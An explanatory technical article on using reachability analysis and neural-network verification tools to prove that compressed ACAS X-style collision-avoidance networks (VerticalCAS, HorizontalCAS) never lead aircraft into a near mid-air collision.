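# Reachability analysis as a formal safety check for neural-network aircraft collision avoidance

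## Collision avoidance tables and the networks that replace them

Reachability analysis works out every state a system could reach, given where it may start and how it may move. If none of those states is dangerous, the system is safe as long as the assumptions about its movement hold. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied the method to neural networks that choose avoidance manoeuvres for an aircraft. They did so because simulation checks only a finite number of encounters, and a network that behaves well in all of them may still fail in another.

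Collision avoidance is the last of several layers that keep aircraft apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes two earlier layers: strategic separation, such as the rule that eastbound flights take odd altitudes and westbound flights even ones, and tactical separation, such as instructions from air traffic control. If both fail, an onboard system has roughly a minute to help prevent a collision. The aircraft that carries the system is the *ownship*, the aircraft it must avoid is the *intruder*, and the stretch of flight in which the two come close is an *encounter*. Systems in service issue traffic alerts, which draw the crew's attention to a nearby aircraft, and resolution advisories, which recommend a manoeuvre. From here on, *advisory* means the recommendation that the system gives each second, including "clear of conflict" (COC), which means that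 no manoeuvre is required.

The event to avoid is a *near mid-air collision* (NMAC), in which two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same time. These limits form a cylinder around the ownship, with a radius of 500 ft, that extends 100 ft above and below it. An intruder 150 ft directly overhead is outside the cylinder, as is one 600 ft away at the same altitude. An NMAC need not be a collision, since most of the cylinder is empty air, but the safety proofs treat any entry into it as a failure.

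### The ACAS X family

Airliners today carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is rule-based. It extends both flight paths in a straight line, compares the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance with thresholds, and selects a climb or a descent. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS produces many nuisance alerts in dense airspace, and that changing any rule can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict.

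The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded since 2009, does not use the hand-written rules. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, describes the logic as a numeric lookup table optimised by dynamic programming against a probabilistic model of the airspace. About once a second, the system estimates where both aircraft are, looks that situation up in the table and gives the best advisory it finds there.

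ACAS X comes in several variants. ACAS Xa is the successor to TCAS on large crewed aircraft and advises climbs and descents. ACAS Xo extends it to special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches. The variants for unmanned aircraft (Xu), small unmanned aircraft (sXu) and helicopters (Xr) also advise turns, because these aircraft often cannot climb or descend as quickly as an airliner. Standards exist for Xa and Xo (2018), Xu (December 2020) and sXu (December 2022). The standard for Xr was still a draft in March 2026, when EUROCAE, a European standards body, invited comments on it in *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026).

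A system can have a published standard long before it enters service. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows large aeroplanes to carry either the current version of TCAS or ACAS Xa, and its requirement does not cover unmanned aircraft. Two months later, EUROCONTROL still could not give a date for the first equipped aircraft in European airspace because some components lacked approval, and it listed Xu and sXu as not approved there. In the United States, Maggard (2023) reported in the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* that the agency's equipment standard for Xa had been in force since February 2020 but that nobody had yet applied for certification under it. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), which summarises a bill that would start rulemaking to require Xa on airliners, still treats certification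 as a future step. Flights with unmanned aircraft and helicopters have been experimental, with demonstrations of Xu on NASA's Ikhana aircraft and three flight-test events with an Xr system in a report that the FAA hosts.

What the standards specify, then, is a table. Neural networks enter as a research proposal for storing that table in less memory.

### How dynamic programming fills the table

Some ACAS X systems were still under development and not publicly available in 2019, so Julian and Kochenderfer wrote two open-source systems. VerticalCAS is loosely based on an early version of ACAS Xa and advises climbs and descents. HorizontalCAS is loosely based on an early version of ACAS Xu and advises turns. Both treat an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes.

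Each state $s$ in the model is a short list of numbers that describes the encounter at one moment. The actions $a$ are the advisories. The transition probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the encounter will be in state $s'$ one second after the system gives advisory $a$ in state $s$. The reward $R(s,a)$ expresses what the designers want. In both systems it penalises NMACs, alerting, reversing the direction of an advisory, and strengthening or weakening one. VerticalCAS also discourages advisories that take the ownship through the intruder's altitude, and HorizontalCAS penalises a return to COC after a turn while the aircraft are still on a collision course.

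The model is probabilistic because it is uncertain how hard each pilot will manoeuvre. VerticalCAS represents this uncertainty coarsely, with three possible accelerations for each aircraft. Each advisory permits a range of accelerations, and the middle of the range has probability 0.5 and each end 0.25. The intruder's range is one eighth of gravity up or down, with the same probabilities. This gives nine combinations, and any particular pair of extremes has a probability of 1 in 16.

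From these parts the computation builds a score $Q(s,a)$ for every advisory in every state. All scores start at zero, and the computer then sweeps through the states again and again, applying the Bellman update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the average score of the states the encounter may reach a second later, assuming the system then picks the best advisory available. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes the scores converge. *Value iteration* computes them in repeated sweeps over the states. In its simplest form, the first sweep records only immediate rewards, so the NMAC penalty appears only in the NMAC states. The second sweep carries the penalty back to states one second away from an NMAC, the third to states two seconds away, and so on until the scores stop changing. Julian and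 Kochenderfer used a Gauss-Seidel variant, which reuses each new score at once, and it finished in a few minutes. The policy is to give the advisory with the highest score in each state.

As a made-up example, suppose the penalty is 1 for an NMAC and 0.01 for an alert, $\gamma$ is 1, and one second remains. COC leads to an NMAC only if both pilots' accelerations take their worst-case values, which has a 1-in-16 chance, so COC scores −0.0625. A climb advisory rules out the NMAC and scores −0.01, so the table selects the climb. If the alert penalty were 0.1 instead, the climb would score −0.1 and the table would select COC, despite the 1-in-16 chance of an NMAC. The real penalties are presumably very different, but the table still weighs risk against the nuisance of alerts, so the best-scoring advisory can leave some probability of an NMAC, and a network that copied the table perfectly would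 have the same flaw.

### VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Relative altitude (±8,000 ft); vertical rate of each aircraft (±6,000 ft/min) | Distance to the intruder (up to 50,000 ft), its bearing and its relative heading; speeds fixed at 200 ft/s (ownship) and 185 ft/s (intruder) |
| τ | Seconds until loss of horizontal separation, 0 to 40 | Seconds until loss of vertical separation, 0 to 80 |
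| Previous advisory | 9 values | 5 values |
| States in the table | About 36 million | About 22 million |

The variable τ (tau) keeps the tables this small. A full description of an encounter needs three dimensions of position and velocity. VerticalCAS controls only the vertical dimension, so it reduces the horizontal ones to τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft are too close horizontally. When τ reaches 0, only vertical separation can prevent an NMAC. Once τ reaches 0, it stays there, because an intruder flying alongside at the same speed could remain close for a long time. In HorizontalCAS, τ represents the vertical dimension instead, and the aircraft must be at least 500 ft apart horizontally when τ = 0.

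The state includes the previous advisory because the reward penalises reversals and other changes of advice, and in a Markov decision process the reward can depend only on the current state and action. Without the advisory from a second earlier, the reward function could not penalise a change.

VerticalCAS has nine advisories: COC, "do not climb", "do not descend", a descent or a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min, and strengthened descents and climbs to at least 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min. Each advisory sets a range for the ownship's acceleration. For a plain climb advisory, the range is 8.33 to 16.2 ft/s² until the aircraft reaches the target rate. The strengthened climb to 1,500 ft/min has the same target rate but is more urgent, with an acceleration of at least 10.7 ft/s². An aircraft that already complies keeps its current vertical rate. HorizontalCAS has five advisories: COC, weak left, weak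 right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1 to 2 degrees per second and a strong turn is 2 to 4. In the model, the intruder can turn at up to 1 degree per second in either direction.

The two open-source tables are research systems. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) put the full state spaces of ACAS Xa and Xu at up to 10,000 times the size of these tables.

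### A network in place of the table

A table grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and certified avionics have little memory. The original ACAS Xu tables needed hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers can shrink a table by downsampling, which deletes entries where neighbouring values barely differ. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues report in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* that this was enough for ACAS Xa, whose tables are smaller to begin with, but left ACAS Xu at about 2 GB. The latest variants of one flight management computer have 512 MB of memory, according to Christensen and colleagues. Researchers replaced an early research version of the ACAS Xu table with 45 small networks that together take up about 5 MB. The case for networks therefore rests mostly on the variants that advise turns, such as ACAS Xu.

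The network learns to reproduce the table's scores. It could in principle learn just the best advisory, but ACAS X also uses the scores to settle on an action when several intruders are present, and for that it needs to know how much worse the second-best advisory is. Julian and Kochenderfer use networks of *rectified linear units* (ReLU). Each hidden layer takes the numbers $x_i$ from the layer before, multiplies them by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and replaces every negative result with zero:

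$$x_{i+1} = \max(0,\; W_i x_i + b_i)$$

The last layer returns one score per advisory, without the cut-off at zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_i$ and offsets $b_i$ until the scores are close to those in the table.

Close is a slippery notion here, though. Say the table gives a climb −1.0 and a descent −1.2. A network that returns −1.15 and −1.05 is off by 0.15 on each, and it now prefers the descent. A network that returns −0.85 and −1.35 is off by exactly as much and still prefers the climb. Ordinary squared error cannot distinguish between them. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore use an asymmetric loss. With $e$ for the network's score minus the table's score, and $N$ for the number of advisories, it charges:

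- $e^2$ if the network over-values the best advisory or under-values any other, since neither mistake can change the choice;
- $c\,(e^2 + |e|)$ if it over-values an advisory that is not the best;
- $c\,(N-1)(e^2 + |e|)$ if it under-values the best advisory.

They set $c$ to 40. The factor $N-1$ compensates for having only one best advisory and $N-1$ others, and the term $|e|$ helps training keep reducing the error when it is already small. With nine advisories, the network that swapped climb and descent has a loss of about 62 on those two scores, while the one that kept them in order has a loss of 0.045.

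The loss discourages changes of advisory. It does not rule them out.

Each system has many small networks instead of one large one, which reduces the time needed to evaluate each network. VerticalCAS has nine, one for each previous advisory. HorizontalCAS has 40, one for each combination of previous advisory and eight values of τ (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 seconds). In use, HorizontalCAS rounds τ down to the nearest of these values. At 29 seconds, for example, it uses the 20-second network and so treats the loss of vertical separation as nearer than it is. Every network has three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units. Each VerticalCAS network has 2,934 parameters.

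The nine VerticalCAS networks occupy 103 KB, compared with 1.22 GB for the table they replace, and select the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. The 40 HorizontalCAS networks occupy 442 KB, compared with 40.6 MB for their table, and select its advisory 97.9% of the time.

The two size comparisons appear to use different baselines. The VerticalCAS networks have no input for the intruder's vertical rate, because Julian and Kochenderfer's safety analysis considers only intruders in level flight. The 1.22 GB figure, at four bytes a score, is for the whole table, which covers 39 intruder rates. The level-flight part alone would take about 32 MB, so the like-for-like saving is roughly 300-fold instead of 12,000-fold. For HorizontalCAS, 40.6 MB is close to the size of just the eight τ layers that the networks cover, and a table of all 81 layers would exceed 400 MB.

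The agreement figures are harder to interpret. Disagreement in one state out of twenty could be harmless if all of it lies along the boundaries between advisories, where the scores nearly tie and either choice would do. It could also include a state where the ownship has two seconds to avoid a collision. An average over the table doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also doesn't cover the points between grid values, where the table uses its nearest entry and the network computes its own output.

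### What simulation and single checks leave open

Developers of collision avoidance systems rely heavily on simulation. They build statistical models of how aircraft meet, generate large numbers of realistic encounters, and run the system through them faster than real time. EUROCONTROL describes this as the main basis for developing ACAS X. Simulation is good at estimating how often failures occur, but it is much weaker evidence that a failure never occurs. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) encountered a small example of this problem in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, using a toy controller for a car that must rock back and forth to escape a valley. They divided the car's states into 341,523 cells and listed the actions that the network could choose in each. A verification tool that accounts for every point in a cell found 344,127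 pairs of cell and action, and random sampling with 100 samples missed one of them. Even a single miss makes sampling useless for a guarantee if the missed action is the one that causes a crash.

Verification tools can also prove statements about the network itself for every input in a range, which leaves no gaps between samples. A typical property is that the network advises a turn if the intruder is dead ahead and close. Reluplex, one of these tools, checked ten such properties on prototype ACAS Xu networks, including that an intruder approaching from the left produces a strong right turn. But each property concerns only one evaluation of the network at one instant, so engineers call it *open-loop*. Julian and Kochenderfer regard these properties as sanity checks.

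The safety property is *closed-loop*. The aircraft must never enter the NMAC cylinder while the network controls the ownship and is re-evaluated every second as both aircraft move. Each advisory changes the geometry at the next evaluation and also determines which network is used, since there is a separate one for each previous advisory.

VerticalCAS supplies a case in which every single answer is sensible and the sequence is dangerous. Suppose the pilot responds three seconds late. The intruder is slightly above the ownship, and the network advises a descent, as it should. The pilot is still carrying out an older climb advisory, so the ownship rises through the intruder's altitude. Now the intruder is slightly below, and the network advises a climb, which is again the right answer for that instant. Then the descent advisory from three seconds ago takes effect, and the ownship sinks back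 towards the intruder. The advice keeps reversing, the response keeps lagging behind it, and the aircraft hover around the same altitude while τ runs out. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a three-second delay to their analysis of VerticalCAS, many NMAC states became reachable through reversals of this kind. (Their method errs towards including too much, so this shows that the safety proof fails, and not that a real encounter must end that way.)

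The open-loop property "advise a descent when the intruder is just above" can hold at every step of that encounter. Simulation might reveal the pattern, but only if it included pilots who respond slowly and the timing happened to be right. Even a million runs without a collision would not rule out some other combination of altitude, climb rate and delay that keeps the two aircraft on a collision course.

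## What the network can advise within a cell

An encounter can begin at infinitely many altitudes and climb rates, so no computation can follow every encounter separately. Reachability analysis instead groups them into *cells*, each a small box of states together with the previous advisory and τ. A VerticalCAS cell might contain every encounter in which the intruder is 100 to 110 ft above the ownship, the ownship is climbing at 500 to 600 ft/min, τ is between 12 and 13 seconds and the previous advisory was COC. The analysis has to determine which advisories the network could give in that cell before it can work out where the aircraft may go next.

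### Advisory sets

The *advisory set* of a cell contains every advisory that the network gives somewhere in the cell. Write $\tilde{Q}_p(s,a)$ for the score that the network for previous advisory $p$ assigns to advisory $a$ in state $s$. For a cell $c$ with previous advisory $p$, the advisory set is

$$A_c = \{\, a : \text{at some } s \in c,\ \tilde{Q}_p(s,a) \ge \tilde{Q}_p(s,b) \text{ for all } b \,\}$$

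The set contains every advisory that ranks first, alone or tied, at one or more points in the cell. If the cell lies well inside a region where the network always advises a climb, the set has one member. If the boundary between two advisories runs through the cell, the set has at least two.

From here on, the analysis ignores where in the cell the aircraft are. It allows every advisory in the cell's set at every point of the cell, including points where the real network would never give it. This makes the method sound. At each second of a real encounter, the state lies in some cell, and the advisory that the network gives there belongs to that cell's set by definition, so the analysis follows it along with any others in the set. The analysis therefore considers every sequence of advisories that the real network can produce. If none of the sequences it considers leads to an NMAC, no sequence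 from the real network does either.

The argument is valid only if each cell's set contains every advisory the network can give there. Extra advisories don't invalidate it, so a tool that computes these sets may include too many advisories but must not leave any out.

The extra advisories make the analysis less precise in cells that straddle a boundary between two advisories. Suppose a cell covers intruders from 0 to 10 ft above the ownship, and the network advises a climb when the intruder is less than 4 ft above and a descent otherwise. The set for that cell contains both advisories, so the analysis must consider an ownship that climbs towards an intruder 9 ft above it, even though the network would never advise that climb. If the next cell also straddles the boundary, the analysis must again consider both advisories, and it can produce a path of climbs and descents that occurs in no real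 encounter. When such a path ends in an NMAC, it is called a *spurious counterexample*, and the proof fails although the network may be safe.

Smaller cells reduce the problem but don't remove it. In three dimensions, halving every side of every cell makes the strip in which the analysis mixes advisories about half as thick. It also produces eight times as many cells overall and about four times as many that touch a given boundary.

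Most cells are far from any boundary between different advisories. In the toy example of the car in the valley, Julian and Kochenderfer found only 2,604 more cell-action pairs than cells. Each cell has at least one possible action, so more than 99% of the cells have exactly one. VerticalCAS has nine advisories, compared with three actions for the car, so a larger share of its cells probably have more than one.

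### Asking about one advisory at a time

To build an advisory set, a program sends a verification tool one query for each advisory. For "descend", the tool searches for a point that meets three conditions at once: its inputs lie within the cell, each layer's values follow from the previous layer's according to the network's weights, and the score for "descend" is at least as high as each of the other eight.

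If the tool finds a point in the cell where the network advises a descent, it returns "satisfiable" and the point, and the analysis adds descent to the set of possible advisories. Anyone can check this result by running the network once at that point. If the tool proves that the network cannot advise a descent anywhere in the cell, it returns "unsatisfiable". Sometimes a tool runs out of time before reaching either result. The analysis can still add the advisory to the set, which keeps the result sound but makes it somewhat less precise.

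(The direction of the inequality depends on the network. VerticalCAS recommends the advisory with the highest score, while the ACAS Xu networks return costs and the lowest one wins. Julian and Kochenderfer describe a query in which the target action scores lower than the others, even though their controllers choose the highest score. Either this is a slip or they reversed the signs first.)

This separation makes the method fairly general. The queries don't involve aircraft motion, so any verification tool that can handle the network can answer them. The advisory sets also stay the same when the assumptions about pilots change, so one computation can serve many reachability runs. For the toy car, nearly all the computation went into the advisory sets, and following the reachable cells through time took a couple of seconds.

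### How Reluplex and ReluVal answer a query

A ReLU network is linear except where its hidden units replace negative numbers with zero. Each unit is either *active*, passing its input on, or *inactive*, returning zero. Once every unit's mode is fixed, the whole network is linear and ordinary linear programming can settle the query. But a VerticalCAS network has 125 hidden units, which makes $2^{125}$ combinations of modes, or about $4 \times 10^{37}$, so a usable tool can try only a tiny fraction of them.

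Reluplex does this by extending the *simplex method*, a standard procedure that searches for values satisfying a set of linear equations and bounds by adjusting a few variables at a time. It first solves the linear part of the query, allowing a hidden unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs each inconsistent unit by changing either the input or the output, and uses simplex steps to restore the equations. If a unit needs repeated repair, Reluplex splits the query into one branch where the unit is active and another where it is inactive. The search ends when Reluplex finds values that satisfy all the constraints, or when every branch has failed and the query is therefore unsatisfiable.

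ReluVal starts with the range of each input in the cell and computes the range that each hidden unit can take, layer by layer, until it reaches the scores. If the score ranges show that another advisory always beats the target, the query is unsatisfiable. If they are too wide to tell, ReluVal splits the cell and repeats the process on each part.

A network with two hidden units is small enough to analyze by hand. Suppose it has one input $x$, which runs from −1 to 1 across the cell, and hidden units $u = \max(0, x)$ and $v = \max(0, -x)$. It scores a climb at $1.5 - u$ and a descent at $v$. Can it advise a descent anywhere in the cell?

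| Range of $x$ | $u$ | $v$ | Climb score | Descent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (whole cell) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 (left half) | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 (right half) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 |

Over the whole cell, the descent score could be as high as 1 and the climb score as low as 0.5, so the two ranges overlap and cannot rule out a descent. Splitting the cell once shows that the climb score is higher than the descent score throughout each half, so the query is unsatisfiable and the advisory set contains only the climb.

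The first attempt failed because it combined a climb score of 0.5, which occurs only at $x = 1$, with a descent score of 1, which occurs only at $x = -1$. Plain intervals don't capture the fact that both scores depend on the same $x$. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) describe how the error grows with depth, since every layer takes in a box that is already too large and makes it larger.

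ReluVal gets tighter bounds by keeping them as expressions in the inputs for as long as it can, a method called *symbolic* interval analysis. For example, if $x$ lies between −1 and 1 in a cell and two scores equal $x + 2$ and $x + 1$ throughout it, their ranges are 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, which overlap. Subtracting the expressions shows that the first score is always 1 higher.

Symbolic bounds are exact as long as each unit stays in one mode throughout the cell. They lose precision when a unit is *unstable*, meaning active at some points in the cell and inactive at others. Both units in the example are unstable on the whole cell but stable on each half. A small cell tends to have few unstable units, so ReluVal is fast on small cells, and a million tiny queries may take no more computation than a few large ones.

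Reluplex gives the same result on the example by splitting on a unit instead of on the input. If $u$ is active, $x$ is at least 0, so $v$ is 0 and a descent would need $x \ge 1.5$, which is outside the cell. If $u$ is inactive, the climb score is 1.5 and $v$ cannot exceed 1, so a descent is again impossible.

### The two tools compared

For the toy car, Julian and Kochenderfer ran Reluplex, ReluVal and random sampling on the same 341,523 cells. With three actions per cell, that is just over a million queries. ReluVal finished in 73 seconds on one processor, while Reluplex took 57,360 seconds, or almost 16 hours. Sampling, which had missed an action, took 173 seconds.

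Reluplex returned 344,130 pairs, three more than ReluVal. The extra actions do occur, but at points just outside the cells in question, which Reluplex accepted because it allows a small numerical tolerance at the edges. They disappeared when Julian and Kochenderfer reduced the tolerance. For a safety proof, these three errors are the harmless kind. (Rounding inside a verifier can also hide a real advisory, which is a more serious matter for certification.)

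The collision avoidance networks need far more queries:

| Network | Tool | Queries | CPU time | Average per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, first study | Reluplex | 32.8 million | 175 hours | 19 ms |
| VerticalCAS, second study | ReluVal | 52.5 million | 5.54 hours | 0.38 ms |
| HorizontalCAS | ReluVal | 14.8 billion | 227 hours | 0.055 ms |

The first VerticalCAS study has 3.65 million cells, with nine queries each. The second divides altitude into 380 segments, vertical rate into 43 and τ into 40 one-second segments, which makes 653,600 boxes. Julian and Kochenderfer call these boxes cells and don't include the previous advisory in them. Each box needs 81 queries, for nine advisories in each of nine networks, so the total should be 52.9 million, slightly more than the 52.5 million they report. HorizontalCAS has 74.1 million boxes of position and relative heading, and each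 needs 200 queries, for five advisories in each of 40 networks.

ReluVal was about 50 times faster per query on VerticalCAS than Reluplex, even though the networks had grown from 20 to 25 units per layer. Some of that speedup must come from the smaller cells. On the toy car, where the cells were identical, ReluVal was nearly 800 times faster. Its speed made HorizontalCAS feasible, taking nine and a half days of processor time instead of the roughly nine years needed at Reluplex's 19 ms per query. The queries are independent, so either workload can be split across many processors.

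### Why cells are finer near an NMAC

Cells can vary in size and don't have to follow the score table's grid. The table has 65 altitude values. In the second VerticalCAS study, Julian and Kochenderfer divided a narrower range, from 3,000 ft below to 3,000 ft above the ownship, into 380 segments. The segments average about 16 ft, but they are narrower where the intruder is close to the ownship's altitude and wider elsewhere. For HorizontalCAS, they used smaller cells near the NMAC region and in the areas that lead to it.

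The analysis counts a whole cell as unsafe if any part of it lies within the NMAC limits. If a cell stretches from 90 to 290 ft above the ownship, the analysis would count an intruder 280 ft above as a near collision, and that alone could make a proof fail. A mixed advisory set is also more harmful at close range. If the analysis wrongly allows a descent for one second, there is plenty of time to recover when the aircraft are 2,500 ft apart vertically, but not when they are 150 ft apart with two seconds left.

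Using small cells everywhere would solve this. However, halving every side of the 653,600 VerticalCAS boxes would raise the number of queries to over 400 million, most of them in places where the answer hardly matters. That would still be feasible with ReluVal, but HorizontalCAS would need more than 100 billion queries. Larger cells require fewer queries, but each query takes longer because the cell contains more unstable units and more boundaries. When Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged the HorizontalCAS cells by 5% of the distance to the intruder on each side to allow for sensor error, ReluVal took about a hundred times as long. Another option is to refine only the cells that create false paths, but this applies only after a proof has failed.

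### Verifiers since 2019

Both tools now look dated. Developers enter newer ones each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which runs every tool on the same problems, with a time limit for each problem, on hardware of equal cost. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, including problems on networks thousands of times larger than those for collision avoidance. Vibecheck, which two researchers used an AI coding assistant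 to write in two months, came second with 3,108.

The leading tools still combine linear bounds with splitting, as ReluVal does. They run on graphics processors, choose the bounds by optimisation, and can split on the mode of a unit as well as on the input.

For a reachability proof, correct "unsatisfiable" answers matter more than fast ones. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and none for vibecheck, but these counts include claims of a counterexample that came without a valid one. Those errors would only add a spurious advisory to a set, whereas a false "unsatisfiable" would remove a real advisory and break the proof. One such error in 3,000 answers would mean thousands of missing advisories among 52.5 million queries. The real rate on small cells is presumably much lower, since the competition favours difficult problems, but it can't be determined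 from these results. The organisers would eventually like tools to supply a checkable proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer. The 2026 rules already address the kind of error that Reluplex made at cell edges by requiring a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated region.

Another approach is to compute tighter bounds in a single pass, without splitting. Khalife and colleagues add constraints that connect the hidden units with one another and solve an optimisation problem for each bound. On one input region of the ACAS Xu networks, their bounds on the first output are 93 units apart on average, against 373 for α-CROWN, the bounding method inside α,β-CROWN, and 5,242 for CORA, another verification tool. Their tightest method takes about 258 seconds per bound, not counting a preparatory step, whereas α-CROWN handles a whole network in 3.1 seconds and CORA in 0.16. At 258 seconds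 each, the 52.5 million VerticalCAS queries would take more than 400 years. Small cells would take less time than this large region, but they also need the extra precision less. The method looks more useful where a region is large and splitting it further takes a lot of computation.

### What the ACAS Xu benchmark proves

The ten properties that Reluplex checked on the prototype ACAS Xu networks have become a standard test for verifiers. The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units in six layers. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each problem had a 116-second time limit. Khalife and colleagues also verified three of the properties on every network they apply to.

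All ten properties are open-loop, so they don't cover what happens after the network issues an advisory, and they apply to only part of the state space. Properties 3 and 4, for example, only forbid clear-of-conflict (COC) for certain intruders that are close and ahead, so a network that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy both. A faster verifier would prove the same properties sooner without extending what they cover.

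Some entries in the competition come closer to a closed-loop question. In the benchmark *cersyve*, the designers build the system's movement and its controller into the network under test, and the verifier must show that no state in a safe region leads out of it. The designers note that, unlike with ACAS Xu, the property must hold over the entire state space. But the benchmark's systems have only two to six state variables, and it needs a second network to describe the safe region.

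An advisory set is also open-loop, since "the network cannot advise a descent in this cell" is the same kind of statement as an ACAS Xu property. The reachability method checks whether the network can give each advisory in every cell, for every previous advisory. It also adds a model of aircraft movement to determine which cells each advisory can lead to.

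## Where the aircraft can be one second later

For each advisory $a$ in the advisory set of a cell $c$, the analysis computes a *successor region* $R_{c,a}$, which contains every state the encounter could reach one second after any point in the cell, under any acceleration or turn rate the advisory permits. The *successor cells* are the cells that this region touches. Each has $a$ as its previous advisory and a τ one second lower, or 0 if the countdown has finished.

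Like an advisory set, the region may include too much but must not leave anything out. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that the analyst can therefore allow for an imperfect model of the aircraft by enlarging the region until it includes whatever the model's errors might add.

### The VerticalCAS bounds

Let $h$ be the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, $v$ and $w$ the vertical rates of the ownship and the intruder in feet per second, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ their accelerations. VerticalCAS assumes that each acceleration stays constant for one second. An aircraft that starts the second at rate $v$ then climbs $v + \alpha/2$ feet during it, so the new values are

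$$h' = h + \left(w + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\right) - \left(v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\right), \qquad v' = v + \alpha, \qquad w' = w + \beta, \qquad \tau' = \max(0, \tau - 1)$$

The safety analysis considers only intruders in level flight, so $w$ and $\beta$ are zero and the first equation becomes $h' = h - v - \alpha/2$.

To bound $h'$ over a whole cell, take the worst value of each term. The new relative altitude is smallest when the intruder starts as low as the cell allows and the ownship climbs as fast and accelerates upwards as hard as it can. It is largest in the opposite case. This gives four inequalities:

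$$h_{\min} - v_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_{\max} \;\le\; h' \;\le\; h_{\max} - v_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_{\min}$$

$$v_{\min} + \alpha_{\min} \;\le\; v' \;\le\; v_{\max} + \alpha_{\max}$$

Near an advisory's target rate, the range of accelerations has to extend to zero, because a pilot who reaches the target stops accelerating.

In one example cell, the intruder is 200 to 210 ft above the ownship, and the ownship's climb rate is between −5 and −4 ft/s, so it is descending. The advisory is COC, and the pilot may accelerate by up to 3 ft/s² either way. One second later, the relative altitude is at least 200 + 4 − 1.5 = 202.5 ft and at most 210 + 5 + 1.5 = 216.5 ft. The climb rate is then between −8 and −1 ft/s. Of the 14 ft range in relative altitude, 10 ft come from the height of the cell, 1 ft from its range of climb rates and 3 ft from the pilot's freedom to accelerate.

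These limits form a rectangle, but the aircraft cannot reach two of its corners. The intruder can be as little as 202.5 ft above only if the ownship accelerated upwards at 3 ft/s², and the climb rate can be −8 ft/s only if the ownship accelerated downwards at 3 ft/s². The corner where both hold would require both accelerations in the same second, as would the opposite corner, at 216.5 ft and −1 ft/s.

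Julian and Kochenderfer remove these corners by adding twice the new altitude to the new climb rate, which cancels the acceleration:

$$2h' + v' = (2h - 2v - \alpha) + (v + \alpha) = 2h - v$$

The right-hand side depends only on where in the cell the encounter started, so

$$2h_{\min} - v_{\max} \;\le\; 2h' + v' \;\le\; 2h_{\max} - v_{\min}$$

In the example, the rectangle alone allows this sum to range from 397 to 432. The new constraint narrows the range to between 404 and 425. On a plot of altitude against climb rate, the constraint's two limits are slanted lines that cut off the impossible corners, leaving a parallelogram with exactly three quarters of the rectangle's area.

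The parallelogram is almost as small as it could be. The exact set of reachable states is a hexagon with an area of 73 (in feet times feet per second), compared with 73.5 for the parallelogram and 98 for the rectangle. Adding a pair of bounds on $h' + v'$, a sum in which the old climb rate cancels instead of the acceleration, would make the region exact but barely shrink it.

Unlike the rectangle, the slanted constraint assumes that acceleration is constant over the second. If the pilot accelerates upwards at 3 ft/s² for half a second and then downwards at 3 ft/s² for the other half, the climb rate ends where it began, but the ownship is 0.75 ft higher than it would have been in steady flight. The sum $2h' + v'$ is then 1.5 lower than the formula predicts, and the state can lie outside the parallelogram. It still lies inside the rectangle, whose limits hold for any acceleration within the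 range. Widening the slanted limits by 1.5 at each end would cover every such case here.

### How many cells the region touches

The analysis stores only whole cells, so it rounds the successor region outwards to cell boundaries and loses its exact shape. The benefit of the slanted constraint therefore depends on the size of the cells around the region. The table below shows the example on three grids, each with cells 1 ft/s wide in climb rate. It leaves out cells that touch the region only along an edge or at a corner.

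| Altitude side of each cell | Successor cells, rectangle only | With the slanted constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ft | 14 | 14 |
| 5 ft | 28 | 22 |
| 1 ft | 105 | 81 |

With 10 ft cells, the constraint removes no cells, because every cell that contains part of a cut-off corner also contains part of the parallelogram. As the cells shrink, the share it removes approaches one quarter. The most threatening combination, an intruder at 202.5 ft with the ownship descending at only 1 ft/s, is reachable, so the constraint correctly keeps it. The constraint reduces computation and removes some of the spurious paths that would have started from the impossible corners.

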